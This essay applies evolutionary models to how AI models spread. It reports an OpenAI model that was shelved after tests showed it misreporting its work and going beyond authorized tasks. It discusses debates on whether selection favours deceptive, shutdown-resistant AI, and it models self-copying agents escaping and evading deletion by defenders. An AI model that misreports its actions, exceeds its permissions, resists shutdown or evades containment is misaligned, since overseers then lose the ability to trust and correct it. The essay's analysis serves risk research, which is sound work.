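OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do.

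Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. This persistence may have been part of the problem, since the model could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to balance staying within limits with pushing through obstacles.

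We don't know whether users would have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose they would have, with a relative fitness r of 1.2. The Moran formula then gives it a 0.17 chance of taking over 100 places, but the formula assumes that one copy is already in the population, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public. The chance of takeover is a·ρ, where a is the probability that the provider releases the variant and ρ is the fixation probability, and here a was zero.

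The release decision also affects what we can learn from models on the market. If a provider holds back variants that finish more tasks but exceed their permissions, the released models will look more restrained than the full set it trained. An estimate of training's effect based on released models would therefore include the effect of the release decision. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale, so release decisions can differ even between models with the same version number.

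OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that between the two, the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. When 6.1 was cancelled, Digital Trends reported that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have influenced its successor without ever being released, which a count of public copies would miss.

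### Cursor loses and regains OpenAI's models

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It also refused to supply future models during the notice period, so Astra, its next major model, would not be available in Cursor under that contract, however much developers might have wanted it.

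OpenAI was willing to give up users partly to keep a rival from copying what its models could do. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, and its owner Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI used outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. In the Moran process, a variant never gives up a place, and doing so would bring no such benefit, because its copies can't become the parents of a competing type.

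According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), developers could get around the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI API key to Cursor, though the key wouldn't work with features such as autocomplete and background agents. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension or switch to another model. Each option would have changed the cost or convenience of using OpenAI's models, and so their fitness among Cursor users, without changing the models themselves.

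Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, moved quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown as promising to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, whereas Tom's Guide gives the figure as about 5 per cent of model traffic. On either measure, OpenAI was risking only a small part of Cursor's business.

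The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, 2026), so we can't tell how much the agreement depended on safeguards and how much on money.

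In evolutionary-graph terms, OpenAI announced that it would delete a link and then kept it. A contract could make its models lose or regain thousands of places even if no developer had changed their mind about the models' quality.

### How users' preferences reach the models

Users had some influence in most of these cases, through their ratings, complaints or spending. But firms decided how to interpret and respond to each signal, and didn't give all users equal weight. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and a few very large customers accounted for most of the tokens that kept usage high after the GPT-5.6 discount.

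Firms also changed course quickly. OpenAI cut Luna's price after three weeks, withdrew the GPT-4o update and reversed GPT-4o's removal within days, and replaced the shelved Astra with a new version after seven weeks. The Cursor dispute lasted longest, at 96 days from notice to agreement. All these periods are shorter than one generation if a generation is the average stay in OpenRouter's data, about five and a half months. A takeover usually needs many generations, so the provider could revise r many times before the takeover had progressed far.

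An estimated r can still help forecast the next few weeks if no provider is about to change its terms. For a one-year forecast, knowing the providers' costs, contracts and release plans would be more useful.

### Does competition force firms' choices?

One could reply that providers don't have much choice. A firm that withdraws popular models or charges too much loses customers to its rivals, so in the long run the market determines the provider's choices. The economist Armen Alchian argued more generally in 1950 that competition keeps the firms that make profits, even if they arrived at their decisions by luck or imitation.

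Competition removes inefficient firms, but slowly enough for large differences in productivity to persist. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is above five to one.

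Selection among AI providers may be weaker still because there are so few of them. In a Moran population of five firms, one that is as fit as the others takes over with probability 0.2, and a 10 per cent advantage raises this only to 0.24. The model is a crude description of firms, which can grow, merge or coexist, but it illustrates how little we can infer about which decisions were best when only a handful of firms compete.

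Customers also don't treat AI providers' products as interchangeable. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept strong demand even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. A provider can therefore charge more or release later than its competitors without losing all its customers.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence of this freedom. OpenAI was competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers at the time, and Bloomberg reports that it was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. We don't know how much the delay hurt OpenAI. Competition may also have influenced how long the delay lasted, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

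Competition seems to limit firms most among cheap models, where customers can easily compare prices. Willison lists Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna at the same price, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. But Google charged 15 times as much for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model he lists, so the pressure isn't uniform even among cheap models.

Even if competition left Anthropic and OpenAI no choice about those two prices, each model's r would still depend on the other's price. If Anthropic found a way to serve Haiku at half the cost and lowered its price, Luna would become less fit without any change to Luna, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to lower Luna's price too.

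## Whether selection by firms is natural selection

Providers set the prices, defaults and release dates that determine how far a model spreads. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection still acts on AI systems. If he is right, we could predict some traits of future models without knowing what any firm wants.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes his test for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The first three steps below are Lewontin's conditions.

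1. Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents instead of one, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers fine-tune existing models, and they reuse successful architectures and data even when they train a model from scratch.
3. Different variants spread at different rates. Hendrycks calls the degree to which a system spreads its fitness.
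4. Therefore natural selection acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
6. Therefore the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose a company uses two AI agents, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Managers are more likely to keep the second, so it spreads further, even if neither agent wants to survive.

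The first three steps are hard to dispute. Unlike the Moran process, they don't require a fixed population, exact copies or random variation, and a merged model with two parents can satisfy them. The failures of the Moran assumptions are therefore no objection to step 4. But the conditions are so weak that Hendrycks's examples include car designs, musical genres and legal systems.

### The step that needs more than three conditions

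Lewontin's conditions don't lead from step 4 to step 6, because they imply that some traits will spread but not which ones. Step 5 fills the gap with a generalisation from organisms, and we need a reason to think it also holds for AI models.

The Price equation shows how selection by firms can differ from selection among models that copy themselves. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 for how hard they are to switch off, an average of 2. If customers want models that they can easily stop, developers might make three successors of the first, two of the second and one of the third. With faithful inheritance, the average falls to 10/6, or about 1.67. If instead the models copy themselves and people try to delete them, they might leave one, two and three successors respectively, and the average rises to 14/6, or about 2.33. All three conditions for natural selection hold in both cases, but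 the covariance between the trait and the number of successors is negative in the first and positive in the second because the selection pressures differ.

Hendrycks expects a positive covariance under human selection because of competition. He argues that the people who choose AI systems are seldom free to choose the safest, since a firm that does so may lose to one that doesn't. For example, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught. In an appendix he therefore drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection, because he sees no point in denying that selecting an AI to make it more competitive is natural selection.

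That is a claim about customers, rivals and regulators, which we have to check separately from the three conditions. Hendrycks's main evidence is historical. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later systems learned in ways that their developers only partly understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance. It doesn't show that they would also accept a system that resists correction, which might be less useful to them.

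The appendix also states the conditions more strictly, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help to cause the difference in spread, and offspring must retain the variation "without developmental bias", meaning without a systematic change between parent and offspring. The transmission term of the Price equation measures this change. AI developers introduce such a bias whenever they train a fault out of a new version. If retraining took half a point off every successor in the second case above, the average would end at 1.83, below where it started, even though selection favoured the models that are hard to switch off. The strict conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a trait can evolve without them, but a developer who introduces a bias can reverse the effect of selection.

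### More and less Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition to show that selection occurs, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody decides which individuals reproduce.

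*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Some populations lie close to the standard case and others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they reproduce without any source of variation. The same comparison can be made for AI models.

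| Dimension | Standard Darwinian case | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors that supply variation | Practically exact, so variation comes from developers |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals' models, through merging and distillation |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small fine-tunes, but also new designs |
| Source of success | The individual's own features | Also price, default settings and contracts |
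| Foresight | None | Developers plan the changes and choose what to release |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Foresight can enter both when someone designs a variant and when someone decides which variants to keep, and they think the second matters more. A breeder who relies on random mutations can still produce a docile animal by choosing the parents.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet breeders have made many breeds less aggressive by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping them from reproducing. Other breeders have bred dogs to fight. Domesticated animals can therefore be dangerous, and Boudry and Friederich say the same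 of AI systems that an army might select for lethality.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that none of the many existing definitions reliably separates domestic from non-domestic populations. For AI models, we can instead ask who decides whether another copy will run. At present, that is nearly always a person or a firm. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

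One objection is that a model could work out how people were selecting models and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. They know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, as a Darwinian explanation would require.

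Harris's model offers a possible reason. In it, deception increases as long as deceptive programs benefit from it, even though people control how much computing power each program gets. Breeders can select against biting because they notice when a dog bites, but they can't select against a trait they don't detect. Human control of copying therefore isn't enough to rule out Hendrycks's conclusion, although deception would increase slowly if it gave only a small advantage.

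### Does the market select whatever firms intend?

Competition may keep developers from selecting against a dangerous trait even when they can recognise it. Boudry and Friederich point to other risky technologies in response. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight exposed security failures and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. In both industries, though, regulators knew which failures to look for. Boudry and Friederich concede that this is harder with AI, which has many more uses and whose workings are opaque even to its makers.

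The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition keeps profitable firms, however they reached their decisions. He started from the premise that firms can't know in advance which decision will bring the highest profit. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection.

He illustrated this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long every car still moving is on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the cars will be without knowing why any driver chose the road. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the cars still moving will be the ones on that road, though no driver has changed course.

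Hendrycks's view of AI firms is close to Alchian's argument. Some firms may intend to build cautious models and others may not care, but if only one kind of model earns enough to pay for its successor, that kind will remain. Foresight in designing a model doesn't refute the argument, because Alchian allowed for firms that plan.

Edith Penrose attacked the biological comparison in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Organisms compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can support. Firms have no such tendency to multiply, and people start and expand them because they want profits, so any explanation of why firms compete has to include human motives. Firms can also try to change their environment instead of adapting to it. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had used only as an illustration.

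For AI models, the answer depends on the part of the market. Unlike Alchian's drivers, who can't move the petrol stations, a large provider can change its market by cutting a price, changing a default or refusing to supply a competitor's tool, so Penrose's objection is strong here. It is weaker for the many small companies that run open models for others, since each has to take the market roughly as it finds it. If these companies copied the pricing of whichever rivals did best, a Moran process could describe how a pricing policy spreads among them, but the individuals in that process would be the firms, and the models would be their products.

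### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from the environment and nobody sets the criteria.

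Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. Parasites that nobody had designed evolved in it. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three authors also think some current techniques are moving in that direction, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding benchmarks used as tests, so they still decide what counts as success.

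They also disagree about whether breeding will keep working. Farmers select cattle for traits like milk yield, which have little effect on whether a farmer can control a cow. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that this closes the gap in ability that makes human control possible. Boudry counters that chess programs have long been better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only propose moves, while an agent with access to a company's computers can use its ability in more ways, so the example is weak evidence about agents.

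Another argument is that control is already scattered. Anyone can modify an open model, and a platform may select for engagement where the original developer selected for caution. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan. He says that having many breeders makes selection less coordinated but not blind. That is a fair reply to the claim that this is natural selection, but it doesn't make a model bred by a criminal any less harmful.

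Boudry published a short version of his case in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeared on 2 July. They stress that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, without understanding what is inside it, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws.

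Both sides made concessions. Müller and colleagues accept that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that they consider catastrophe less likely as long as people keep the kind of control that breeders have. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that AIs that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could be a grave danger. Boudry now thinks this is bound to happen at some point, by accident or through malice. In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still expects that defenders could contain such agents, as they have contained computer viruses. His opponents want precautions based on the worst plausible outcome.

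### Why containment might fail

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that any imperfect attempt to remove self-copying AIs would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees. The branching process can show how large the effect is.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running without permission. Each makes a new copy at rate 1, and defenders delete each at rate 1.25. The strain will die out, but it makes about 1,000 × 1/(1.25 − 1) = 4,000 more copies first. Suppose one new copy in 10,000 is a variant that defenders find less easily and delete at rate 0.8. The chance that a variant's line survives is 1 − d/b, where d is the deletion rate and b is the copying rate, which gives 0.2. The expected number of surviving variants is 4,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the chance that at least one survives is about 8 per cent.

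| Deletion rate for the original strain | Share of copies that are harder to find | Chance that a variant survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 1 in 100 | 99.97% |

Faster deletion helps because it leaves less time for variants to arise (middle row), so resistance is not inevitable even when defenders miss some copies. The bottom row is more worrying because an agent that can write code might produce a better evader on purpose, whereas random copying errors rarely would. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in a press release that evolvable AI could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Boudry's comparison with computer viruses is reassuring only if AI agents are not much better than viruses at changing themselves.

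### What evidence would decide

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess whether an AI system "can become a lineage". They list five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- It has some way of changing them.
- Something selects among the results, such as rewards, market performance or success in avoiding detection.
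- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

A system could have all five and still never evolve. To show that an ecosystem had formed, we would need to observe agents copying themselves over several generations without human approval, and to find that inherited differences between them affected how many copies they left. The copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite meet only the first condition. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have inherited differences, but people set the test they have to pass.

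A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents running on OpenAI models had already broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. That was a serious loss of control, but its relevance to the dispute about evolution depends on whether the agents left modified copies that kept copying themselves after the attack.

Hendrycks and Boudry also disagree about what happens while people remain in charge. We could test this by tracking one trait, such as resistance to being switched off, through successive releases and using the Price equation to separate the change due to selection from the change that arises between a model and its successor. Hendrycks's argument would gain support if models with more of the trait attracted more users or successors, and developers couldn't remove it as fast as selection added it. Boudry's would gain support if the trait's average level kept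 falling. He cites a claim that competition has pushed firms towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. But scores would also rise if models got better at recognising tests, a weakness of behavioural testing that Müller and colleagues point to.

OpenAI acted like a breeder rejecting its own product when it reversed the flattering GPT-4o update and when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both cases support Boudry on selection, but they also support his opponents on variation, because training produced behaviour that OpenAI hadn't wanted.

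### Which Moran assumptions return

As long as firms breed the models, the Moran process can at most describe competition among firms, or among users who copy one another's choice of model. If models spread on their own, some of the process's assumptions apply again.

| Assumption | Firms breed the models | Models copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined individual | Fails for models, may hold for firms or users | Returns, as the running copy |
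| Fixed population size | Holds at most for scarce places such as defaults | Returns once the available computers are full |
| One replacement at a time, with deaths blind to type | Fails when a provider moves its users together | Returns for copying, but not for removal |
| Rare, undirected variation from a single copy | Fails | Only the single copy returns |
| Fitness belongs to the variant | Fails, because firms set prices and access | Returns in part, since defenders also affect it |

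If agents copied themselves, each copy would count as an individual again, because no provider would reload a lost copy from a stored file. An agent whose last copy disappeared would be extinct unless someone had kept the weights. Drift would therefore matter again, mainly while a variant was rare. Two copies with the same weights could still count as different types, since an agent may also pass on its prompts, memories and tools.

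The population size would take time to become fixed again. An agent that had just escaped would have many unoccupied computers to copy itself to, so the branching process would describe its early growth. Once self-copying agents had filled the computers within their reach, a copy could spread only by displacing another.

Deaths would still depend on type. Defenders who learned to recognise one strain could delete thousands of its copies in an hour and leave its rivals running. This would be more like the retirement of a model than the random deaths in a Moran process. Variation would still be directed too. Boudry and Friederich think that AIs in control of their own reproduction would probably plan their own evolution, so selection might not be blind even after people had lost control. Harris's model of programs that design their successors would be a better starting point for such a population,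 with drift added and with agents instead of people obtaining the computing power.

A variant's fitness would depend mostly on the variant itself, because no firm would be setting its price. But defenders probably notice common strains sooner than rare ones, so a strain's advantage would shrink as it spread. Two equally capable strains could then each hold about half the machines for a very long time, because defenders would delete a larger share of whichever strain pulled ahead.
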